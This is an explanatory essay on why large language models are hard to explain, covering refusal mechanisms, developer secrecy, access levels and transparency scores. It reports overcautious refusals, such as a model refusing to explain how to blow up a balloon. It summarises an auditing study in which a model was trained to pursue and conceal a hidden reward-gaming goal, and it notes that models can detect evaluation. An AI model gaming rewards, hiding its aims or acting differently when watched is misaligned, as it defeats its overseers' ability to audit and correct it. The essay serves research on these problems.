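# Why large AI models resist explanation: secrecy, funding and the lag behind model development

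## What it means for a model to resist explanation

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers can record every calculation a model performs but in most cases still cannot say why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers call this opacity, and they call the work of reducing it explainable AI or interpretability.

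People who write about opacity tend to blame one of three causes: companies keep their models secret, explanation gets too little money and priority, or training produces systems so complex that our understanding of them lags years behind their abilities. It matters which cause applies to which kind of question, because the remedies differ. A disclosure law, for example, would help with secrecy but do little about complexity.

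### From text to answer

A model first cuts the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, each list holds 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "balloon" comes to reflect the "blow up" before it. Another operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the program converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred rounds.

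Most of a model's arithmetic has the form y = f(Wx), where x is the list of numbers going in, y is the list coming out, f is a simple fixed function and W is a large grid of numbers called weights. The weights stay the same for every user and question until the developer trains the model again. The model computes the lists x and y, called activations, afresh for each input. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, and the leading commercial models are much larger.

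The weights start random. During training, the program reads a passage, assigns some probability p to the token that comes next, and computes an error L = −log p, which is large when p is small. It then calculates the slope of the error with respect to each weight w and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and scored answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

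Nobody writes the rules that a finished model uses to answer. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, noted that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the material the system learns from. Training then sets the values of the weights. Reading those values would explain little, because networks often represent abstract properties in ways that do not map onto individual weights. Anyone who has the weights can print out every multiplication behind an answer, but the printout will not explain the answer.

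### One refusal, four questions

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) report that a version of Llama-3.1-8B they had trained refused to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" Its reply began with an apology, declined to help with anything that might cause harm, and recommended caution when handling balloons. Asking why the model refused can mean at least four things.

The input question is which parts of the input affected the model's output. To study this, Kim and Kim removed words from prompts and measured how the probabilities for the first token of the reply changed. They inspected 79 harmless prompts by hand and found that the influential words were the risky-sounding ones in 48 prompts and the words that carried the meaning of the request in only seven.

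In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) linked refusals to the input even more clearly. They asked 16 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to rate how offensive a text was, with and without a description that gave the model an identity, such as a Muslim person or a transgender woman. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B refused about 17% of the requests that included an identity and none of those without one. Its successor, Qwen2.5-32B, refused no requests of either kind. The description therefore accounts for the older model's refusals, but not for why the newer model answers the same prompts. That difference must lie in the models, and editing prompts will not reveal how it arose.

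The origin question is what in the training data or training process made the model behave this way. Kim and Kim answered it for the balloon refusal by experiment. They trained small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Each refusal had a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. When they deleted only the stock sentences, Llama answered 71% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions on one benchmark, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test but rose from 2% to 6% on another.

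The apology was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the rate of answering harmless questions fell back to 44%. A fixed opening of any kind seems to make the model more likely to react to surface features of the request. In a further test, they attached the stock refusal only to training examples containing a chosen word. With "shoot" as the word, the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. For harmless "money" questions, the rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42% when the chosen word was something else. The word-by-word account is therefore incomplete, though the main effect of the stock sentences is large and was found by changing the training data.

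Knowing that 256 examples produced the habit does not reveal what they changed inside the network. Explaining the mechanism means identifying the internal steps that led from the input to the output. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer with refusals where the request breaks a safety rule. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contains one prompt for each kind of refusal, and each of those is paired with a near-identical prompt that the models answered. Subtracting the activations for the answered prompt from those for the refused one, then averaging the differences, gives a direction in activation space associated with refusing.

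The directions for the two kinds of refusal were similar in all six models, with peak alignment between 0.70 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The two kinds differ mostly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that early processing determines whether the model refuses and later processing specifies the grounds. This similarity is only a correlation, but earlier studies of safety refusals tested causation by removing or adding such a direction, which changed whether the model refused.

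This answer does not identify the words in the balloon question that set off the process, or trace the shared direction to any training example. Son and colleagues had to train their own versions of three models for a clean comparison, partly because developers of standard models often do not disclose how they trained them to refuse.

The policy question is which of the developer's decisions, such as an instruction, a filter or a training target, produced the behaviour. For example, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training target between its models o3 and GPT-5. o3 was trained to judge the intent of a request and then refuse or comply, while GPT-5 was rewarded for being as helpful as a safe answer allows. A user who notices that GPT-5 gives a partial answer where o3 refused outright is seeing the result of that change.

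In other cases a separate program makes the decision. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, programs called classifiers screened each prompt first. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5; a weaker model answered them, or the system refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged misuse potentially catastrophic and could not yet separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut diversions of biology questions by about 85%.

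For someone who asked Fable 5 at launch what a lab result meant, this policy answer is the one that matters. Examining Fable 5's activations would have been useless, because it had none for that prompt. But the policy answer is incomplete, because the classifier is itself a trained AI system. Explaining why it flagged this wording and let another through raises the same input and mechanism questions about a smaller model. Users may also have no sign that a policy exists. Fortune (2026) reported in June that one Fable 5 restriction weakened answers without notice, and Anthropic's documentation described it as not visible to the user. The company estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic.

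### Opaque to whom

A system is opaque to a person who cannot explain its behaviour. A user who meets the balloon refusal, an engineer at the company and an outside researcher are in different positions to explain the model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is opaque without saying to whom. Zednik builds on a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 for scientific computer simulations: a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output.

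What people need to know about a model depends on their role. Zednik gives the example of a bank that uses a trained model to score loan applicants. The clerk needs to know what to type in and which number to pass on. An engineer who wants to fix a bad score has to find the internal variables that produced it, and a regulator wants to know whether the system breaks discrimination law.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis of machine learning, the starting point for much of the later literature, identifies three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since reading code and mathematics is a specialist skill. The third is scale, because learning systems combine so many variables, in ways no one designed, that even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow the logic. The hidden Fable 5 restriction is an example of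 secrecy. Scale is what made the refusals studied by Son and colleagues hard to explain, since the researchers had the weights on their own computers and still needed hundreds of matched prompts to find one shared direction.

Literacy and scale are less distinct as obstacles to understanding than they seem. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that people with the skills to understand a system may still fail to do so because it has too many connections to check, or because a retrained version replaces it before they finish.

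The law professor Frank Pasquale gave secrecy its fullest treatment a year before Burrell, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), which covers credit scoring, search engines and finance. He described three ways of keeping a system closed. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty of confidentiality. Obfuscation is hiding information in an excess of it, as when a firm answers a request with 30 million pages. Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" and judged that secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies.

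Pasquale's definition, which treats all opacity as remediable, was reasonable for the search rankings of 2015. For language models it assumes too much, because it rules out the possibility that a model could stay unexplained once the files are open. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity, including the cases this definition leaves out. Opacity is shallow when only users don't know the reasons and the institution could find them out if it chose. In standard opacity, the experts don't know the reasons either. Deep opacity is the kind that experts could not remove even with their best efforts.

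Anyone can check that the behaviour of large models is currently unexplained, but the claim that it is unexplainable in principle remains a conjecture. Wood and Rebera hold that language models are opaque in principle as well as in practice, partly because the governing mathematics may not yet be known, people cannot fully identify what the layers mean, and training settles part of the program without a human overseeing it. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but none shows that an explanation is impossible, and "not yet" suggests that the mathematics could still become known. Humphreys used the term "essential" opacity for systems whose relevant elements a person cannot possibly know, but Zednik notes that he meant impossible given that person's time, money and computing power. Better methods can change what a person is able to know within those limits.

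### What counts as an explanation

Much of the public debate confuses explanation with similar things, including transparency. Transparency means access to information, such as published weights or rules. It may not produce any understanding, and Pasquale describes a case where it backfired. When governments required plainer disclosure, financiers responded with more complex transactions. He calls transparency "an interim step on the road to intelligibility".

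Predicting what a model will do is also different from explaining why it does it. Someone who has watched a model refuse fifty harmless questions containing the word "shoot" can predict the next refusal without knowing its cause. Someone could also understand the model's internal steps correctly and still have to run it to learn what it will output on a new prompt.

A justification gives reasons that would make a decision acceptable. Müller argues that people often want this. An applicant whose bank says only that the system rejected the application wants to know whether the grounds were fair, and a causal account of activations would not settle that. In the examples above, Kim and Kim explain the balloon refusal without justifying it. Anthropic's argument about catastrophic misuse offers a justification for blocking biology questions broadly, but it doesn't explain why any particular question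 was blocked.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. The balloon reply gave a plausible reason for refusing, the need for care around balloons. But Kim and Kim's training examples had paired refusals with reasons, so the model had learned to write a reason after a refusal. One way to check the stated reason is to ask a different question about balloons. If concern about balloons produced the refusal, the model should also refuse to answer "How do I inflate a balloon?" If it gives instructions instead, the stated reason did not produce the refusal.

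### Three claims and a test

With these distinctions in place, the three usual reasons for opacity become claims that evidence could count against.

The secrecy claim is that people outside the developing company cannot explain a model's behaviour because the company withholds the weights, training data, instructions and filters they would need. If secrecy were the only obstacle, the company's own staff could explain the model, and so could anyone working on a model released in full. Disclosure scores measure how much companies withhold, but the claim also assumes that outsiders could explain the model if they had the withheld material, which the scores don't measure.

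The funding claim is that researchers could explain large models but lack the money, staff or computing power to do so. It implies that more spending would yield a reasonable increase in understanding.

According to the lag claim, researchers would still be years behind even with full access and ample funds. One reason would be the models themselves, which may, for instance, store many concepts in the same neurons (a hypothesis called superposition). Another would be how quickly new models replace the ones being studied.

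One way to compare the claims, the removal test, is to suppose one cause gone and ask what would still be unexplained, to whom, and under which of the four questions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a case where removing secrecy would be enough. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret. Given access, any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning. Rost argues that the most capable AI models would still be hard for overseers to assess, even with full access to weights and training logs. Rost's reasons differ partly from Burrell's, because they emphasise that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. The comparison rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, which Rost offers as hypotheses.

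The test gives a split result for Fable 5's biology block. Anthropic has explained the policy, so little about why the block existed remains secret. If the classifier's weights were published, outsiders could probe which words trigger it, but somebody would still have to work out the internal steps that lead from those words to a flag.

The test can mislead in two ways. First, one cause may worsen another. Secrecy keeps outside researchers away from the best models, which slows the science and lengthens the lag. Some gains from ending secrecy would therefore appear only after years, and measuring only the immediate effect would miss them. Second, either of two causes may be enough to prevent explanation. If a company withholds a model's weights and nobody could interpret them anyway, releasing the weights alone changes nothing, and neither does inventing a method for reading weights that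 outsiders cannot obtain. Neither cause would seem to matter when tested separately, so for closed models the test has to remove causes in pairs as well as one at a time.

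## What closed developers withhold and which explanations that blocks

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a product or a programming interface (an API), without its weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on closed models. For these models the secrecy claim amounts to a short argument:

1. Some explanations of a model require a certain kind of access to it.
2. The developers of closed models withhold that access.
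3. So outsiders cannot produce those explanations.

The conclusion follows if "require" means that no other route exists. Several of the disputed cases have another route, but it is slower or less certain.

### Seven kinds of access

The table lists several kinds of access a developer can grant to a model and the question each one helps to answer. It starts with the kind every customer gets.

| Kind of access | What an outsider can do with it | Question it opens |
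|---|---|---|
| Text output | Change the prompt and compare replies | Input |
| Output probabilities | Measure effects too small to change the reply | Input |
| Full chain of thought | Read the reasoning text the model wrote before answering | Mechanism in part, sometimes policy |
| Activations and weights | Trace and alter the internal steps | Mechanism, and input more precisely |
| Intermediate versions | Find out when in training a behaviour appeared | Origin |
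| Training data and code | Find the examples behind a behaviour, remove them and retrain | Origin |
| Internal instructions | Read the developer's standing prompt, filter rules and training targets | Policy |

These levels of access are only loosely ordered. Someone who downloads a model's weights also gets its output probabilities and reasoning text, because they can run the model. But weights don't come with training data, and a company can publish its instructions while withholding everything else. Anthropic explained why it blocked biology questions on Fable 5 without releasing the model.

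When a developer withholds output probabilities, users see the token that the model picked at each step but not how likely the alternatives were. Suppose one extra word in a prompt raises the probability that the reply opens with "Sorry" from 5% to 7%. A user who can read the probabilities can see this by running each prompt once, while a user with only text has to collect many replies and count how many open with "Sorry". With n replies to each prompt, the standard error of the difference is √((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93)/n), and the two-point gap exceeds twice that error only when n passes about 1,100. Kim and Kim used first-token probabilities to find which words triggered a refusal. Testing every word of a 15-word prompt at this precision from text alone would be possible but expensive, because it would take more than 17,000 replies.

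Sampling doesn't work for words that a model would hardly ever write. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether the model's text is consistent with physics, a researcher would compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water". Neither word has to be the model's first choice, so its replies may never show which is more probable. Asking the model for the two probabilities doesn't help much either, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computed.

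Replies can suggest how a model might work inside, but no number of them can replace activations, because different mechanisms can produce the same replies. Son and colleagues, for example, found the direction associated with refusing by subtracting one set of activations from another, which can't be done with replies alone. The chain of thought offers a partial view at best, since the reasoning a model writes may not match what it computed.

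Explaining where a model's behavior came from usually requires access to its training as well. Kim and Kim showed the effect of the stock apologies by deleting them from the training examples and retraining the models. They could not have identified which sentences to delete from the weights alone.

### When outputs are enough

In 2024, researchers who audit AI systems were debating the value of black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs but not what happens between. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued against relying on it alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should have and makes a case for its strengths. An auditor can use it to test a system before harm occurs, the same tests work whatever the system's internal design, and the results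 reflect how the system behaves in practice.

The two positions are compatible, since a minimum requirement may not be enough. Both also concern audits, which may only need to establish what a system does. A regulator can learn from outputs alone whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but explaining why it does so is a further task.

For some explanations, though, testing the product from outside works better than having the weights. An outsider who varied the wording of biology questions to Fable 5 and noted which ones were diverted would have learned something about the cause of its biology block that Fable 5's own weights could not have shown.

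Michaelov and colleagues argued more broadly in March 2026 that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates a model, compares it with others, or interprets how it works.

First, the model may change. A finding about a model is of little use if the model behaves differently next month under the same name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could tell if a number was prime, on which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI can recheck the GPT-3.5 results, because the company has withdrawn both versions of that model. OpenAI offers snapshots, which are fixed versions that customers can select. But in October 2026, OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* listed only one snapshot of that model, under the same name as the model, so customers had no separately dated version to choose.

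Second, the product contains more than the language model. It may add a hidden system prompt, filters, web search or a second model, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour. A model connected to a calculator gets more sums right than the same model alone, so someone who sees only the answers could credit the model with the calculator's arithmetic. Likewise, a researcher who assumed that Fable 5 wrote the replies to flagged prompts would have been studying the weaker model that wrote them.

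The third is missing information, such as probabilities and internal states.

These reasons matter more for some kinds of research than for others. A developer could fix the first two by keeping old versions available and offering the model without the surrounding product. Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models could then, in principle, be used for evaluation and comparison, but they rule out using them to trace internal mechanisms. Even open-weight models only "sometimes" allow such tracing, because some questions about mechanism also require training data or code.

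They also list exceptions where a closed model is sufficient. One successful run proves that a system can do a task. A checked mathematical proof is valid whatever produced it. Studies of how chatbots affect people should test the chatbots people actually use. A single harmful reply shows that such replies occur.

Their main advice is to use an open-weight model wherever possible. That is sensible for research on language models in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why Claude gave a particular answer, because explaining Llama's internal steps doesn't explain Claude's. The difficulty of separating the model from the product matters less when the question is which parts of the input led to a response. A user who asks which words led ChatGPT to refuse is asking about the whole product, including its filters. An explanation drawn from outputs may be the right kind for that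 user, provided the product doesn't change before they finish testing it. The first premise is therefore strong for questions about mechanism but weaker for questions about input.

### What the companies offer in late 2026

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from the companies' developer documentation. None of the four large developers considered here gives customers the full chain of thought from its current closed models.

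Anthropic is the most explicit about withholding its models' raw reasoning. Its guide for programmers, *Thinking*, states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Customers can ask for a summary written by a different model, and recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text unless they do. Several models may refuse if customers try to get them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse.

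Anthropic used to show customers more of its models' reasoning. In October 2025, its *Extended thinking* stated that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the newer Claude 4 models returned a summary. In the rare cases where customers needed the full text, they could contact the sales team.

The other three companies have similar rules. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, says the company does not expose raw reasoning but supplies summaries on request. In its sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer could read at most 162 of the tokens they paid for. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries for the Gemini 3 series, and *Gemini の思考*, a newer Google guide with an example for Gemini 3.8 Flash, warns that some summaries may be empty. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes summaries for Grok 4.7, the current version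 of a model family that xAI began.

All four can also send customers an encrypted version of the reasoning, which customers return with their next message so that the model can continue from it. A customer may therefore have the whole chain of thought on their own computer but be unable to read it.

A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself when someone is trying to explain an answer. If a step is missing, the reader can't tell whether the model skipped it or the summariser dropped it. Outsiders testing whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour face the same uncertainty, because they are testing both the model and the summariser.

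OpenAI hides its hosted models' full reasoning by choice, not technical necessity. The guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full reasoning of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, but states that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Developers are also withdrawing output probabilities from their strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove requests for probabilities whenever a model's reasoning is on, and customers cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can switch it off on some cheaper models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna.

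The evidence about Google comes from customers. According to an error message that one customer posted in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support log probabilities, a feature that had worked until that day. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that 3.1 Pro and the newer 3.6 Flash lacked the feature. Reports about the older Gemini 2.5 conflict.

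Companies restrict deeper access even more tightly. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose internal states outsiders can examine, and of none since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 that reports the probability of any word a researcher chooses. Claude is one of the few chat products whose developer publishes even part of the system prompt.

Customers also cannot run their own version of Kim and Kim's experiment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it. Some developers do offer fine-tuning, which means training a hosted model further on a customer's own examples. This would let an outsider add a habit to the model and study its effects.

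### What the Transparency Index measures

Documentation for programmers contains little about training data. The broadest evidence on this comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main data sources or the hardware it trained on. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta all scored in the middle.

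Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Training data matters most for explanation because the origin question depends on it. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on a group of indicators covering basic facts about a model, such as its size, components and architecture.

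A company's total score is a rough guide to how far outsiders could explain its model. Some indicators, such as those for data sources, weights, the standing prompt and the reasoning text, bear directly on the four questions. Others cover water use, the company's organisation chart or its largest government contracts, which may matter to the public but would not help anyone explain a refusal. A company can also score on many indicators by describing something without releasing it.

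DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26. Anyone with suitable computers can study the internal steps of these models, but outsiders know little about the data used to build them. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, ranked among the top three even though it does not release the weights of its flagship model. Its customers can read more about how the company built the model than DeepSeek's customers can, but they can examine less of the model itself.

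The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the researchers changed how they did the scoring. They rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, all of which scored below average. Excluding those four raises the 2025 average to about 49, which removes roughly half of the fall.

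Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report about themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to collect the information themselves. The earlier rise also came from a change in reporting. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, in which the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

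Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies rated in both years. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer. Scores for IBM and Writer rose.

No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December. A journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but the paper covers the 2025 scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 among the models scored, all of which now have newer successors. The index supports the second premise for training data, at least up to 2025, but it is weaker evidence that companies are becoming more secretive.

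### A search for a planted objective

Even if both premises hold, outsiders might still find an explanation indirectly. Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a secret goal and asking four teams to find it.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's replies during training. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to do whatever it believed would earn those scores, even when it knew users would dislike the result. First they trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it on conversations in which the assistant exploited 47 of those quirks. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had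 learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

The four teams had different kinds of access. Two could use sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more recognisable parts, and they quickly found parts related to the biases of reward models. A third team lacked this tool but could search the training data and sample from the model without restrictions. It wrote the start of a note that looked like the model's private thoughts on what to leave out of its answer, and the model revealed the goal when it continued the note. The fourth team had only ordinary API access and did not find the goal.

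This result shows that access can decide whether investigators find an explanation, but not how often it does. The test used one model, and only one team had API access alone, so the failure might partly reflect that team's skill or luck. The teams' access also differed in several ways at once, so it's hard to say how much the fourth team would have gained from the weights alone or the training data alone.

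The design also favoured teams that could search the training data, because the invented documents described the model's quirks openly. In an ordinary model, a habit may come from millions of scattered examples that never mention it. On the other hand, the researchers had trained this model to conceal its goal, which made questioning it less productive than questioning a model without that training.

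After the contest, the researchers compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. Searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders worked best, but some methods that used only prompts and replies also looked promising. One was to have the model speak as a different character, which could draw on the same knowledge without the assistant's tendency to hide it. A team with only API access might have succeeded with that method. The contest therefore supports a moderate version of the argument, that missing access makes some explanations much harder to reach.

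It also tested only one kind of explanation. The teams had to find out what aim the model had learned in training, which mostly answers the origin question. They didn't have to describe the internal steps by which that aim produced a particular reply.

### What the developers cannot explain either

The main objection to the secrecy claim is that developers have full access to their own models and still cannot explain most of what the models do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers with full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku traced internal steps in the model. Their method worked reliably on about a quarter of the prompts they studied, and even for those it captured only part of the computation.

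This is good evidence that access to a model is not enough to explain it. But the argument at the start of this section is only that access is necessary, and the objection doesn't affect that claim. Anthropic's researchers could trace some of Haiku's steps because they had its weights, and nobody outside the company could have traced any of them.

The objection is also strongest for the mechanism question. Insiders are usually well placed to answer policy questions, since they or their colleagues wrote the instructions and filter rules. For origin questions, they can at least change the training data and retrain the model, though finding the responsible examples among trillions of tokens is a serious problem even for them. Publishing a closed model's instructions would therefore answer some policy questions immediately, while publishing its weights would let outsiders start on the mechanism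 question from roughly where the developer's researchers are now.

It is hard to predict from the insiders' record how much outside researchers with access would add. Insiders with full access may have produced only partial explanations because the models are too complex for present methods or because the companies have put too few people on the work, and their record is consistent with both.

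## Whether secrecy is justified and what the law can compel

Companies that withhold weights or training data may have good reasons. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Defenders of secrecy can also point to privacy, copying and lawsuits over training data. Each of these reasons supports keeping some material from some people, but none justifies withholding everything that developers now withhold. Most are also much weaker as reasons to refuse an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

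### Five reasons for secrecy

Competition is a strong reason to withhold weights. Training a leading model is expensive, and a rival that obtained the weights could sell the same service without paying for the training. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, by the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), accepts that trade secrecy can benefit the public by letting innovators recover their investment before others copy their work. But it argues that secrecy is unnecessary where a company could recover the money anyway, such as by being first to market or holding patents. Competition is a poor reason to hide a standing prompt or a refusal policy, and Anthropic, for example, still sells Claude while publishing part of its system prompt.

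Trade secrets normally last only until a competitor works them out from the product or discovers them independently. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this limit often fails for systems that make decisions about people, because each person sees only one result and the operator may hold the only copy of the data. Outsiders can study chatbots more easily, since anyone can send them questions, but ChatGPT's terms of use forbid many forms of reverse engineering. These concerns justify checking an auditor's other clients and limiting what the auditor publishes, but they don't justify shutting out an auditor who doesn't compete with the developer.

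Fear of misuse is also a reason to withhold weights from the public, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Details of safety filters are sensitive too, since they could help people evade the filters. Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases this kind of gaming. The system must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure. People must be able to change that stand-in, the change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must not affect the thing being measured.

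A list of the phrases that trigger Fable 5's biology classifier would probably meet all four conditions, because someone planning a weapon could easily reword the request. The classifier's purpose, which Anthropic has already explained, and its training data are different because users can't change either. But Cofone and Strandburg were writing mainly about people such as loan and job applicants, and one successful evasion of a biology filter could do far more harm than one undeserved loan. Extra caution about disclosure to the public is therefore reasonable, but giving an auditor access on the developer's own secure equipment adds little risk.

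Copying, often called distillation, means training a rival model on a closed model's output. Probabilities and reasoning text are especially useful for this because they give the rival model more to learn from than the answer alone. Any customer could be a rival, so a developer has some reason not to supply either in bulk. But copying requires many examples, and a user who wants one answer explained needs only the reasoning for that answer. Developers could limit the volume or give fuller access to approved researchers. Auditors who agree not to train models on the material don't pose a copying threat either. Anthropic's 2025 documentation invited customers who needed Claude's full reasoning to contact its sales team, which suggests that selective access is workable.

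Of the five reasons for secrecy, legal exposure is the weakest public justification. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that publishes a full list of its training texts gives every rights holder on the list evidence for a claim. That explains why developers stay silent, but if a company may have broken the law, the people it may have wronged have a strong case for being told. The best defence of secrecy is that the law on training remains unsettled in many places, so a company that discloses voluntarily attracts lawsuits that its silent rivals avoid. This is an argument for making every company disclose. Unlike the other reasons, fear of lawsuits gives a developer a motive to keep out even a trustworthy auditor, because a court could order the auditor to hand over what it found.

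Privacy justifies withholding raw training text and user conversations from the public, since both contain personal details. It can also be a reason not to release weights, because models sometimes reproduce passages they have memorised. Privacy doesn't justify hiding which sources a company used, how it filtered them or what instructions it wrote. Hospitals and statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyse sensitive records under supervision, and auditors could work with training data in the same way.

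### Who gains when a system stays opaque

Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators should not take developers' reasons for secrecy at face value, as these replies do. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on another's behalf but has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat the people who build and run decision-making systems, including those based on language models, as agents of the public to varying degrees. A company with such a system may sincerely fear copying or gaming, but it may also want to hide that the system is biased or careless. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work because secrecy removes the evidence they would need.

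Their remedy starts with disclosing how often a system makes each kind of error, and for which groups, which exposes neither trade secrets nor ways to game the system. Suppose a lender's system rejects 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid but accepts only 20 of every 1,000 who would have defaulted. Defaults cost the lender money, while wrong rejections mostly harm the applicants, so the imbalance suggests that the lender designed the system for its own benefit. Under the proposal, a pattern like this, or a large gap between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could rebut only by justifying the pattern.

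A lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate the first of those two error rates, and it controls most of the data for the estimate. Regulators might need to require an experiment, such as approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off.

A developer's control over disclosure can matter even if nobody lies, as recent events at Anthropic show. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line as a concession. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes one such choice. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor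 of two. In a fuller version, which an outside evaluator read in confidence, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic also thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but readers could not tell how close the figure was to two.

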